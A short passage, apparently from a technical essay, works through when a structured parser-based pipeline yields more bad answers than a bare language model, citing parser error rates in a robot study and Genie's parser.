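When the bare model gives bad answers only 1% of the time on a narrow task, there is little room for parser errors. If q is 0.1% and r is still 60%, the structured path gives more bad answers than the bare model once the parser misreads more than 1.5% of requests. The best parser in the robot study and Genie's parser both had error rates more than three times that limit. Both used models from 2024 or earlier, and newer models may well do better, with or without the structure.
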